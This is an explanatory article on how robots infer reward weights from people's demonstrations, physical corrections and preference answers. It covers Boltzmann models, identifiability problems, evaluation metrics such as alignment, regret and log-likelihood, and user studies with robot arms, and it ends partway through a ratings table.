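# User studies of reward learning: do robots infer what real people want from demonstrations and corrections?

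## What a robot infers from a person's teaching

Reward learning is a set of methods in robotics and machine learning for estimating what a person wants from how they behave. The person might show a robot how to do a task, push its arm when it goes wrong, or say which of two movements looks better. An algorithm uses that evidence to estimate a *reward function*, a rule that scores behavior, and the robot then plans the behavior with the highest score. A programmer could write the rule by hand instead, but would usually forget something, and a robot that maximizes an incomplete rule can do what nobody wanted.

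The best-known branch, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers a reward function from demonstrated behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for good behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derived early methods that assume the demonstrator behaves optimally. Roboticists have since extended the idea to people, who do not behave optimally. Developers mostly test these methods on simulated people, but only experiments with real people can show whether the methods recover the right reward from someone who pushes clumsily, loses track of the laptop, or cares about something the programmers never listed.

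### Features and weights

A robot arm might carry a full cup of coffee across a table, with an open laptop on one side of its route and a person on the other. People will disagree about which paths are better.

To score a path, the robot needs *features*, measurable aspects of behavior. Three will do here: how upright the cup stays, how far the cup keeps from the laptop, and how far it keeps from the person. The robot measures each feature at every moment and adds up the values along the path ξ, which gives a short list of totals, φ(ξ). The reward is a weighted sum of those totals:

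R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + w₃φ₃(ξ)

The numbers w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the *reward weights*. Someone who would rather have hot coffee near their elbow than near their laptop has a larger weight on distance from the laptop than on distance from the person. This linear form is standard, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) bases its account of IRL on it.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the robot already has the features and lacks only their weights, so inferring what a person wants means estimating a handful of numbers. The robot can then reuse those weights in new situations. If it has learned a weight on distance from laptops, it can plan around a second laptop on a different desk, which a memorized path would not let it do.

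### Demonstrations, corrections and preference queries

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes every act of teaching as a choice from a set of options. The robot learns from the option the person picked and from the other options it assumes they had.

In a *demonstration*, the person performs the whole task by guiding the robot's arm by hand, steering it from a keyboard, or working in virtual reality. The options are all the paths the person could have shown. One demonstration gives evidence about many weights at once, such as those for keeping the cup upright, avoiding the laptop, and reaching the destination. But nobody writes down the set of options, and Jeon and colleagues point out that the robot may get it wrong. If lifting the arm high over the laptop is physically awkward, for example, the robot counts the high route as one the person rejected,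 even though the person could hardly have taken it.

A *correction* is a push partway through a task. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, whose own running example is a robot carrying a coffee mug, turn a push into new weights as follows. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeping the two ends where they were and letting neighboring points follow smoothly. It treats the bent path as the one the person intended. Then it compares feature totals:

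new w = old w + α [φ(intended path) − φ(planned path)]

Here α sets the size of the step. If the push increases the distance from the laptop by 0.3 and reduces uprightness by 0.1, the laptop weight rises by 0.3α and the uprightness weight falls by 0.1α. The robot then replans the rest of the task with the new weights. The person may not have meant to tip the cup, so Losey and colleagues also propose a version that updates only the weight of the feature the person most likely meant to change.

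A correction shows the robot only what is wrong with its current plan. A push bends the robot's path but doesn't change where it ends, so it gives no evidence about where the cup should go. Jeon and colleagues observe the same thing in a small grid world, where a demonstration teaches the robot that reaching the goal is good but a correction does not.

In a *preference query*, the robot shows two paths and the person says which is better, so both know the options. If the person answers without error, choosing A over B means that w · [φ(A) − φ(B)] is at least zero, and the robot can rule out every set of weights that violates this. Bıyık and colleagues note that a pairwise answer carries at most one bit of information, far less than a demonstration. But the robot chooses the question, so it can show two paths that differ only in the tradeoff between laptop and person. It can also choose a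 bad question. In their example, a self-driving car asks whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. An answer would split the remaining possibilities neatly, but no human could give one. They also prove, for the model of human choice described next, that a robot learns at least as much by taking demonstrations first and then picking its questions as it does in the reverse order.

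### From a choice to a probability

A robot could take every choice as proof that the chosen option was best. One slip of the hand would then rule out the person's real weights for good. Most methods use a softer assumption, the *Boltzmann-rational model*, under which better options are likelier but no option is impossible:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β w · φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β w · φ(ξ′))

The sum runs over all the options ξ′, and β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and a large β means the person picks the best option almost every time. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) brought this formula into IRL in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and applied it to whole paths. They derived it by finding the probabilities that match the demonstrator's average feature totals without adding any further preference among paths. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula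 differently, as a description of a person who settles, on average, for something within a certain margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β.

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability it starts with for each candidate set of weights. It multiplies that probability by how likely the observed choice would be under those weights, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

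The robot can carry the coffee cup along three paths. All three keep the cup equally upright, so uprightness adds the same amount to each path's score and doesn't affect the comparison. Each distance runs from 0 for the closest path to 1 for the farthest. The robot considers two sets of weights: "laptop-first", with 0.8 on distance from the laptop and 0.2 on distance from the person, and "person-first", with those weights swapped.

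| Path | Distance from laptop | Distance from person | Reward, laptop-first | Reward, person-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the person's side | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Down the middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Along the laptop's side | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The robot initially considers laptop-first and person-first weights equally likely, and the person demonstrates the path along their own side. With β = 1, a laptop-first person would choose that path with probability e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0.5 + e^0.2), or about 0.44, and a person-first person would choose it with probability 0.24. The posterior probability of laptop-first weights is therefore 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.24), or about 65 percent. With β = 10, the two likelihoods become 0.95 and 0.002, and the posterior rises to 99.8 percent.

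The demonstration was the same both times, and only the robot's assumption about the teacher's reliability changed. In this example, one demonstration at β = 10 shifts the robot's belief exactly as far as ten identical ones at β = 1. The high setting saves the person a lot of work if the assumption is right, but if this person was in fact person-first and let a heavy arm drift, the robot is now nearly certain of the wrong preference. Someone has to pick or estimate β, and its raw values mean little across studies because the formula contains only the product of β and the weights, so doubling every weight and halving β changes nothing. Bıyık and colleagues fix the scale by capping the overall length of the weight vector at one.

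### When different weights produce the same behavior

If the laptop and the person are moved far enough apart, the middle path scores 0.9 on both distances. Its reward is then 0.9 whether the teacher puts more weight on distance from the laptop or from the person, and it beats the alternatives in both cases. A flawless teacher would therefore demonstrate the middle path with either set of weights, so the robot's odds between the two stay even no matter how many demonstrations it receives.

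IRL has had this difficulty, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy, from the start. In the most extreme case, weights of zero make every behavior equally good, so they fit any demonstration. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that matters. Rescaling a person's reward, or adding the same constant to every state, doesn't change what that person would do in any setting. Ambiguity from watching someone in only one setting does matter, because rewards that fit the behavior there can predict different behavior elsewhere. In the paper's example, an agent walks through a maze to a square x and passes a square y on the way. It may value only x, or it may also value y, which happens to lie on a shortest route. In a maze with different walls, where x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four,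 the agent goes to y, which shows that it values y too.

So more teaching at the same table may not help, but teaching at a different table can. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reports that in small grid worlds, what a learner can identify depends on which differences between features the layout makes available, not on the amount of feedback. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that even perfect knowledge of someone's optimal behavior in one environment doesn't determine the reward, but that seeing optimal behavior in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines it up to a constant.

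Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the robot does next. If it will only ever carry cups across this same table, either set of weights works. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the classic result that, for linear rewards, matching the expert's expected feature totals is enough to imitate the expert but does not identify the weights. The wrong weights can cause trouble when someone pushes the chairs closer together and the middle path is no longer a good compromise. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a strong version of this for rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to. Wherever the new environment responds to actions differently from the old one, data from the old one can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained.

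A teacher's mistakes can help a robot infer what the teacher wants. Suppose the teacher in the wide-table example errs exactly as the Boltzmann formula predicts, with β = 10. A laptop-first teacher will stray to the person's side about 27 percent of the time and to the laptop's side less than once in a thousand. After a few demonstrations, a robot that assumes this error model can infer the weights from the mistakes, although it never could from the best path alone. Skalse and colleagues find the same effect in comparisons, where noisy answers of this kind carry more information than perfect ones because the error rate shows *how much* better one option is, not just which one is better. They add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that human demonstrations are rarely either optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

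### Simulated teachers and the people they stand in for

A *simulated teacher* is a program that teaches the robot in place of a person. Researchers give it reward weights and a rule for making mistakes, and it produces demonstrations, corrections or answers. In one set of simulations, Bıyık and colleagues tuned the weights by hand until they produced sensible behavior. They then used a planning algorithm to generate demonstrations that maximize the resulting reward, and drew answers to preference queries from the Boltzmann formula.

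The main advantage of a simulated person is that researchers know the true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, that nobody has access to a real person's reward function, whereas with a simulated person researchers can measure how well the trained robot does by the true reward. Simulation is also fast, costs almost nothing, and lets researchers repeat an experiment as often as they like. Bıyık and colleagues ran some of their simulated comparisons a hundred times each, more than any volunteer would tolerate.

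The simplest scripted teacher is the *oracle*, which always prefers the option with the higher true reward. Lee and colleagues consider that unrealistic and add flaws to it one at a time. One of their teachers answers according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Another gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. A short-sighted one gives more weight to the end of a clip, and others skip a question when both clips are poor or call it a tie when the clips are about equally good. Lee and colleagues concede that a single flaw may not capture real behavior exactly, and *Preference Transformer* (2023) cautions that tests on scripted teachers can mislead.

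A simulated test is easiest for the robot when the simulated teacher makes errors by the same formula that the robot uses to interpret them. Researchers call a mismatch between the person and the robot's model *misspecification*. It occurs with real people, but this kind of simulation has none unless someone adds it.

Some errors in people's teaching come from lack of skill. A robot arm has many joints, and moving it away from a laptop without tipping the cup it holds takes practice. Under the Boltzmann model, a person's errors are random, except that better paths are more likely. But a person who always tips the cup when pushing the arm left makes the same error every time, which makes it look like a preference.

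People also have limited attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who concentrates so hard on keeping the cup level that it passes the laptop at varying distances. They give each feature its own rationality coefficient, so the exponent in the formula becomes a sum of terms βᵢwᵢφᵢ. If a term is near zero, either the person does not care about the feature (wᵢ is near zero) or the person cares but was not paying attention to it (βᵢ is near zero). The demonstrations look the same in both cases. Merker and colleagues call such a feature *underspecified* and have the robot ask about it.

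People also care about things that the robot has no feature for. Suppose the person at the table dislikes having the arm pass between them and the colleague they are talking to, so they push it toward the wall. The robot only has features for tilt, laptop and person. If its update rule attributes every push to those features, it will change weights that were already right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats such omissions as inevitable. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

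A teacher also usually knows they are teaching, whereas the Boltzmann formula describes someone who picks a path because it is good. A person who wants the robot to learn to keep the cup away from the laptop may swing it in a much wider arc than they would ever use to carry their own coffee. If the robot treats that arc as an attempt at the best path, the arc suggests that distance from the laptop outweighs almost everything else.

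## How studies judge whether an inferred reward is right

When the teacher is a real person, researchers have no known reward weights to compare with the robot's estimate. Someone who pushes a coffee cup away from a laptop knows that they want it farther away, but probably not whether distance from the laptop should have a weight of 0.6 or 0.8. The weighted sum is also only the robot's model of what they want. Many developers never face this problem, because they don't test their algorithms on other people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than the authors.

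Researchers who recruit participants can judge an inferred reward in four ways. They can tell participants what to want, so that the researchers know the correct reward in advance. They can test whether the inferred reward predicts choices the robot has not seen. They can show participants the resulting behavior and ask whether they like it, or give them a questionnaire about what matters to them.

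### Telling participants what to want

With an *assigned objective*, the researchers choose the true weights, w\*, and the participant tries to convey them to the robot. The researchers can then score the robot's estimate, ŵ, against w\*, as they would in a simulation. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) consider direct comparisons with w\* impossible in user studies, because nobody knows a participant's weights. This is true when participants use their own weights, but researchers can avoid the problem by assigning the objective.

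Merker and colleagues had people guide a real robot arm carrying a mug and gave everyone the same four goals: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. They repeated the goals before each condition and scored the results against a reward that weighted all four equally. They wanted everyone to care about all four goals so that any difference in the results would come from how the robot had asked for help. Other studies define the target more precisely. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) expressed it in dollar amounts, tested whether participants had understood it, and dropped those who scored poorly.

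When a study assigns participants an objective, researchers can measure how closely the inferred reward matches it. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing preference queries, the instructions defined a target reward, and the researchers computed its correlation with the inferred rewards. On a tabletop task, the median correlation was 0.97 for CRED, against 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods.

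A spoken goal does not determine a set of weights. "Stay away from electronics" and "stay away from people" leave open how much clearance from a person to give up for more clearance from a laptop, and a participant who makes that tradeoff differently from the researchers will look like a bad teacher. Merker and colleagues had a related problem when their robot said it was uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. Some participants took this as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than they had without the hint. Others moved the mug as far away as they could. The standard deviation of the laptop-distance feature was 0.137 with the hint, compared with 0.062 when the robot asked for a demonstration without one. Both interpretations are reasonable, but only the second earns a high score, because the scoring reward increases with distance.

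Participants' own taste can also differ from the assigned reward. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) compared short clips of behavior with each clip's total "true" reward printed above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower reward, because a clip can score well and look clumsy. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* often gave different ratings to runs that had earned similar rewards. A researcher who scores against the assigned reward has to count these choices and ratings as errors, though they may reflect what a household robot should learn.

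A high score against an assigned objective is evidence that people can convey a goal through a particular interface. It is much weaker evidence that the robot would learn what people want when nobody assigns them a goal. Researchers also normally build the target from features the robot already has, which excludes cases where a person cares about something outside those features. The experiments with physical corrections and those with incomplete demonstrations both depend on this design.

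### Comparing weights and comparing behavior

Once w\* is available, researchers can compare the two sets of weights directly. The most common measure is the *alignment score*, the cosine of the angle between them:

alignment = (ŵ · w\*) / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w\*‖)

It equals 1 when the weights point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Doubling every weight leaves it unchanged, as it should. Some researchers use the *squared weight error* instead, which averages over the n features:

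squared weight error = (1/n) Σ (ŵᵢ − w\*ᵢ)²

This does depend on the length of the weight vectors, so it makes sense only if both have the same scale.

The alternative is to let the robot plan with its estimate and ask how good the result is by the true reward. If ξ̂ is the best path under ŵ and ξ\* the best path under w\*, then

regret = w\* · φ(ξ\*) − w\* · φ(ξ̂)

relative reward = [w\* · φ(ξ̂)] / [w\* · φ(ξ\*)]

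Perfect behavior has a regret of 0 and a relative reward of 1. When the rewards are negative, as they are if every feature is a penalty, researchers invert the relative reward ratio.

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) uses a small example to show how these measures can disagree. A robot drives at constant speed to a goal and can choose how tightly it turns. The two features are path length and jerkiness, and lower is better for both. The true weights are [0.5, 0.5], and the two estimates are [0.4, 0.6] and [0.6, 0.4]. The estimates are off by the same amount in opposite directions, so both have an alignment of 0.98 and a squared error of 0.01.

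| Scene | Weights used for planning | True reward of the path | Relative reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | [0.5, 0.5] (true) | −5.84 | 1 | 0 |
| First | [0.4, 0.6] | −5.92 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| First | [0.6, 0.4] | −6.36 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Second | [0.5, 0.5] (true) | −3.39 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | [0.4, 0.6] | −3.56 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Second | [0.6, 0.4] | −3.39 | 1 | 0 |

In the first scene, [0.4, 0.6] is the better estimate, with less than a sixth of the regret of [0.6, 0.4]. When the goal moves, [0.6, 0.4] becomes the better estimate and produces a perfect path. The alignment score doesn't distinguish the two estimates in either scene. Regret does, but measuring it only in the first scene would lead to choosing the wrong estimate for the second.

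A planner's chosen path changes in jumps as the reward weights vary. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe a robot going round an obstacle. It takes the same tight detour over a range of weights, then switches to the other side once path length counts for enough. A large error in the weights may therefore leave the path unchanged, while a tiny one near the switching point changes it entirely.

They prove two theorems about how large the regret can be. The first is that regret has no upper limit for any alignment below 1, however close. Suppose the true weights are [0.5, 0.5] and the estimate is [0.4, 0.6], as before, but now more of each feature is better. Path A beats path B by 110 on the first feature and loses to it by 100 on the second. By the true weights, A is better by 55 − 50 = 5. By the estimate it is worse, since 44 − 60 = −16, so the robot takes B and loses 5. If both feature differences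 are a hundred times larger, the robot loses 500, and the alignment is still 0.98. The same can happen with a more accurate estimate if A's advantage on the first feature is closer in size to its disadvantage on the second.

The construction needs scenes with ever larger feature differences. On a single table, where no path can get more than a meter or two from the laptop, the loss is bounded. For weights of a fixed length, that bound shrinks as alignment approaches 1, so a very high alignment is still worth having. Alignments between about 0.8 and 0.98 are more of a problem, because people are tempted to read small differences between them as differences in behavior.

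The second theorem shows that even if an estimate earns nearly all the available reward in the training scene, its relative reward has no guaranteed minimum above 0 in some test scenes. Suppose a person cares only about keeping the robot away from the laptop, but the robot infers that they care only about keeping it away from the people nearby. If one route in the training scene is farthest from both, the robot takes it and gets a relative reward of 1. If the only routes in the test scene are one that touches the laptop and one that brushes past a person, the robot chooses the first and earns no reward.

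Worst cases may be rare, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also ran simulations in three domains: the path-planning robot with closeness to people as a third feature, a driving simulator with four features, and a drink-serving arm with eight features. They drew 100 random sets of weights at a time, treated some as true and all of them as possible estimates, and computed the measures for each pair of true and estimated weights. They repeated this 40 times, which gave 1,000 combinations of user and scene. The table shows the mean Pearson correlations, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

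| Correlation between | Path planning | Driving | Serving drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and relative reward | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Relative reward in training and in test scenes | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Individual correlations varied widely around the averages, from −0.39 to 0.96 for alignment and reward. In some scenes, nearly every estimate with an alignment above 0.5 performed almost perfectly, but in others an estimate with an alignment of about 0.95 could earn less than a quarter of the attainable reward on the rescaled plots. Serving drinks was the encouraging case, because estimates that earned high reward in training usually did so in testing too, though some correlations were negative even there.

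These simulations involved no learning. The reward estimates were random draws, many of them far from the true reward, and a method that has asked a person twenty sensible questions will produce a narrower set. The correlations could be higher or lower within that set. Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that their planning problems are simple and that they did not study how many published results the issue affects. Their work does rule out treating an alignment score from a user study as a measure of how well the robot behaves.

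Their own suggestion is to test in several scenes. The *normalized reward* used by Merker and colleagues goes some way toward this. They take a large set of test paths, let the inferred reward pick its 20 favorites, and average the true reward of those 20. Then they scale by the range of true rewards in the set, which in the usual form gives

normalized reward = (average of the 20 − lowest in the set) / (highest in the set − lowest in the set)

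In their coffee simulation, the set holds 10,000 paths between many different starting points and destinations, which makes it a broader test than one path in one scene. However, the 20 favorites can all come from trips where reward is easy to earn, such as those that start far from both the laptop and the person, so the score doesn't measure how the robot would handle a difficult trip. The score can also be high when the robot has missed a feature. In one simulated condition, the demonstrations contained no information about height above the table, yet the score started high, apparently because paths that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too.

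Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that robots often shouldn't try to learn exact reward weights. Some weights affect only a few paths, and a robot trying to learn every weight exactly asks as many questions about those as about the weights that matter everywhere. Their method lets the designer define when two reward functions count as similar, and the robot chooses its questions based on that definition. The functions might have to predict the same answers, rank paths the same way, or have a small *EPIC distance*, which compares reward functions while disregarding differences that cannot affect the best behavior. In their experiments, this improved on the standard method by up to 85 percent at learning rewards that transfer to new domains. These definitions of success are better than the angle between two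 vectors, but applying the EPIC distance or comparing full rankings for a participant still requires a true reward, or enough answers to stand in for one.

### Predicting answers the robot has not seen

If participants are to keep their own preferences, researchers can set some of their answers aside. The robot learns from one set of answers, D, and the researchers check how probable it finds the answers in a second set, D_val. This is the *held-out log-likelihood*:

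log P(D_val | D) = log E[P(D_val | w)], averaging over the weights w that the robot considers plausible after seeing D

A robot can be scored on ten held-out questions with two options each by adding up the natural logs of the probabilities it gave to the options the person chose. A robot that gives each option 50 percent scores 10 × ln 0.5, or about −6.9. One that gives 90 percent to the chosen option every time scores about −1.1. A robot that gives 99 percent to an option every time and is wrong once scores about −4.7, so a single mistake at 99 percent lowers the score more than ten correct predictions at 90 percent.

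The main advantage of log-likelihood is that studies can compute it without knowing w\*. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) reports it alongside alignment scores, after noting the published criticism of alignment. But log-likelihood has no natural unit, so a score of −4 may be good for one set of questions and poor for another. Wilde and colleagues also point out that if people's answers are very noisy, the score hardly penalizes wrong predictions. They recommend using it to compare methods, not to judge whether any of them is good enough.

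Predicting people's choices also tests the weights together with an assumption about how people choose. The usual Boltzmann formula compares the total reward of two clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports that people's choices fit better if they are assumed to compare *regret*, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best possible. A robot with the right weights but the wrong model of how people choose will predict badly.

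Wilde and colleagues used log-likelihood in two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, who taught a robot how they would like it to serve a drink. Some answers came from a slider that shows how strongly a person prefers one path, and others from a simple choice with an "about equal" option. Log-likelihood was clearly higher with the slider (p < 0.001). The main validation questions also used a slider, which may have favored that method, though an appendix repeats the test with both kinds of question.

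Newer work drops probabilities and looks only at order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which compares a person's ranking of behaviors with the ranking that a reward function gives. Despite the name it has nothing to do with the angle between weights. It is a form of Kendall's rank correlation:

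coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, Q the number that have opposite orders, X the number tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

In their example, a self-driving car gets a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe trip and a 10 percent chance of a crash is worth 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the person and the reward function disagree only on this one. The coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about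 0.67. It's useful to look at the pairs too, because the coefficient alone doesn't show that the disagreement is about crashing.

Muslimani and colleagues gave the coefficient to 11 reinforcement learning practitioners choosing between reward functions in a small grid world. With it, they picked the one that trained better agents 93 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent when they saw only the reward functions. The coefficient was calculated from a ranking based on the task's own performance metric, which stood in for a human expert, so the experiment did not test how well the coefficient captures what a real person wants. It still looks practical for a robot study, because participants would only have to rank a dozen clips, and in the grid world scores from 12 clips correlated highly with scores from 1,200. The clips have to differ enough to expose a bad reward, and the participants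 have to give their honest preferences.

### Scores on recordings and success on a robot

In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) used a real robot arm to test whether a reward that ranks recorded behavior as people do is also good for training a robot. Their rewards came from Robometer, a large model that estimates from video how far a robot has progressed in its task, rather than from a weighted sum of a few features. They used the original model and four versions that they had trained further on different kinds of failed attempts.

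For the offline test, people rated 250 recorded attempts at five tasks, giving partial credit from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. One score was the rank correlation between this credit and the model's average estimate, and the other measured how well the estimates separated successes from failures. The researchers then used each of the five rewards to train a robot to remove a lid, pour, and stack cups, and counted successes over 20 trials.

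Across the resulting 15 pairs of reward and task, success on the robot correlated at 0.40 with the ranking score (p = 0.139) and at 0.24 with the success-detection score (p = 0.391). Only the original model on cup stacking had both a poor offline score and poor results on the robot. It estimated about half the progress before any cup had moved, because some cups in the scene were already stacked, and training with it cut the robot's success rate from 45 to 5 percent. For the other rewards, the scores predicted success on the robot poorly. On one failed pouring attempt, the version trained on simulated failures gave estimates close to the original model's, but training with it brought success to 60 percent, compared with 35 percent for the original.

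Fifteen pairs are too few to settle how strong the relationship is, since a correlation of 0.40 in a sample that small is compatible with anything from no correlation to one of about 0.75. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues had also used the same 250 recordings to select how much training data each reward should get, which removes some of the weaker rewards and makes a correlation harder to find. During training, they combined the model's estimates with a human's judgment of whether each attempt had succeeded, which partly made up for mediocre rewards. I still think the study supports using offline scores to rule out broken rewards, and running the robot before claiming that one decent reward is better than another.

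### Asking the participants

Participants can also judge the robot's behavior themselves. In the drink-serving studies, Wilde and colleagues showed participants the best path under each inferred reward and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it fit their preferences. The slider's advantage disappeared in these ratings. Simple choices led to slightly better ratings when the questions were random, and the slider did when they were carefully selected, but neither difference was significant.

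Both results can be right because many sets of weights lead to the same path. Two methods can differ in how well they predict a person's answers and still serve the drink in the same way. If the robot will only ever serve that drink, the rating is the result that matters. But a rating of one path is little evidence of how the robot will move in a different kitchen, and small differences won't show up on a five-point scale with 14 to 18 people. Raters also can't tell from a path whether the robot passed the laptop safely because it had learned to avoid it or because there happened to be room.

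Participants' satisfaction with a teaching session should not count as evidence about the inferred reward. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people teach an assigned objective by answering preference queries in four conditions. The conditions varied whether the robot started from an improved estimate of what earlier teaching had failed to convey, and whether it told participants which feature to attend to. Both changes raised normalized reward significantly, and they worked best together. When participants ranked the conditions, however, the differences were not significant, and the improved estimate without the explanation had the worst average rank. Participants were ranking what it was like to teach the robot, and a better estimate inside the robot doesn't make the questions more pleasant to answer.

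The remaining option is to ask people for their weights directly. Psychologists have tested this by fitting weights to people's choices and comparing them with the weights the same people report. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, the correlation averaged between 0.57 and 0.86 depending on the study, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports a lower average correlation, 0.39, between how important parents choosing schools rated each attribute and how much it influenced their choices. Replacing the fitted weights with the parents' stated ones would have changed 464 of 2,828 decisions, or about 16 percent.

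Neither study involved robots, and people have much less practice choosing between arm movements than between schools. A participant may also mean something different by "distance from the laptop" than the robot's formula does. Questionnaire answers are therefore a useful check, particularly for finding out that someone cares about something the robot has no feature for, but they are an unreliable standard for judging weights. Answering a questionnaire may also change what it is supposed to measure. Wilde and colleagues had participants write down their preferences on each of five factors before teaching began because they hoped this would make the later answers more consistent.

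## Experiments with physical corrections toward a target the researchers set

In most experiments on physical corrections, the researchers choose the objective. They show participants the path that the target weights produce and ask them to push a robot arm until it follows that path.

### How a push changes the weights

Robot arms that work near people usually run *impedance control*, which makes an arm behave as if springs held it to its planned path. A person can push down an arm that is carrying coffee too high, but the arm returns to that path when they let go.

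Losey and colleagues keep the springs but let each push change the path they pull toward. The robot stores its plan as a list of waypoints and bends it in the direction of the push:

intended path = planned path + μA⁻¹U

U contains the force of the push at the moment it happened and zeros at all other moments. The matrix A links each waypoint to its neighbors, and μ sets how far the path bends. Without the links, the push would shift only one waypoint.

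The robot then needs the weights that best explain why someone would want the bent path. Losey and colleagues use a version of the Boltzmann formula with a cost for effort, so a bent path is likelier if it raises the reward and stays close to the plan. The exact probability depends on every other path the person could have produced, which takes too long to compute while a hand is on the arm. An approximation reduces the logarithm of the probability to

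w · [φ(intended path) − φ(planned path)] − effort

The effort term doesn't contain w, so it doesn't affect which weights fit best. The first term alone would favor ever larger weights, so the robot subtracts a penalty for departing from its current estimate, ‖w − old w‖² / 2α. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the update rule introduced earlier, in which the new weights are the old ones plus α times the change in feature totals.

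In the derivation, a larger α lets the robot's weights move further from their old values. This update rule is called *all-at-once* because it changes the weight of every feature that the push affected.

The *one-at-a-time* rule changes a single weight per push. Ideally, the robot would compute how changing each weight would alter its best path, then pick the weight whose effect best matches the push. That is also too slow, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The robot then updates the weight whose feature the push changed most. They normalize the features first, since otherwise the robot would always choose the one with the largest numerical scale.

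Suppose a robot arm keeps a cup upright but carries it too high. The arm's weights are 0 on closeness to the table and 0.5 on uprightness, and the target weights are 0.4 and 0.5. Both features run from 0 to 1, and α is 0.5. Someone presses the arm down, which raises closeness from 0.3 to 0.7, but their wrist turns and uprightness falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The all-at-once rule adds half of each change to its weight, giving 0.2 and 0.4. The one-at-a-time rule changes only the closeness weight, giving 0.2 and 0.5.

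After a second push with the same effect, the one-at-a-time robot has the target weights. The all-at-once robot has weights of 0.4 and 0.3, so the person may have to push again to straighten a cup that was upright when they started.

The ranking reverses when the push is clumsier. For example, a push might raise closeness by 0.2 but lower uprightness by 0.3. The one-at-a-time robot then changes only the uprightness weight, in the wrong direction, and learns nothing about height.

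| Push | Rule | Closeness weight | Uprightness weight | Distance from target weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Mostly lowers the cup | All-at-once | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Mostly lowers the cup | One-at-a-time | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Mostly tilts the cup | All-at-once | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Mostly tilts the cup | One-at-a-time | 0 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

Which rule is better therefore depends on how people push, and a simulation can only assume that.

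### Learning from pushes or ignoring them

Losey and colleagues first compared a robot that learns from pushes with one that only runs impedance control. Ten people at UC Berkeley worked with a seven-joint arm that made one mistake in each of three tasks: it tilted a cup, carried it too high, or passed it over a laptop. Everyone did each task twice with each robot. Before each task, they saw the robot's original path and the desired one. They were told to correct the robot with as little interaction as possible.

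With the learning robot, participants pushed less hard and for less time, and the arm came closer to the desired behavior (p < 0.0001 for all three measures). They also gave it much higher ratings, except for predictability:

| Rating from 1 to 7, higher is better | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the participant wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little effort | 1.25 | 5.10 |
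| Collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 |
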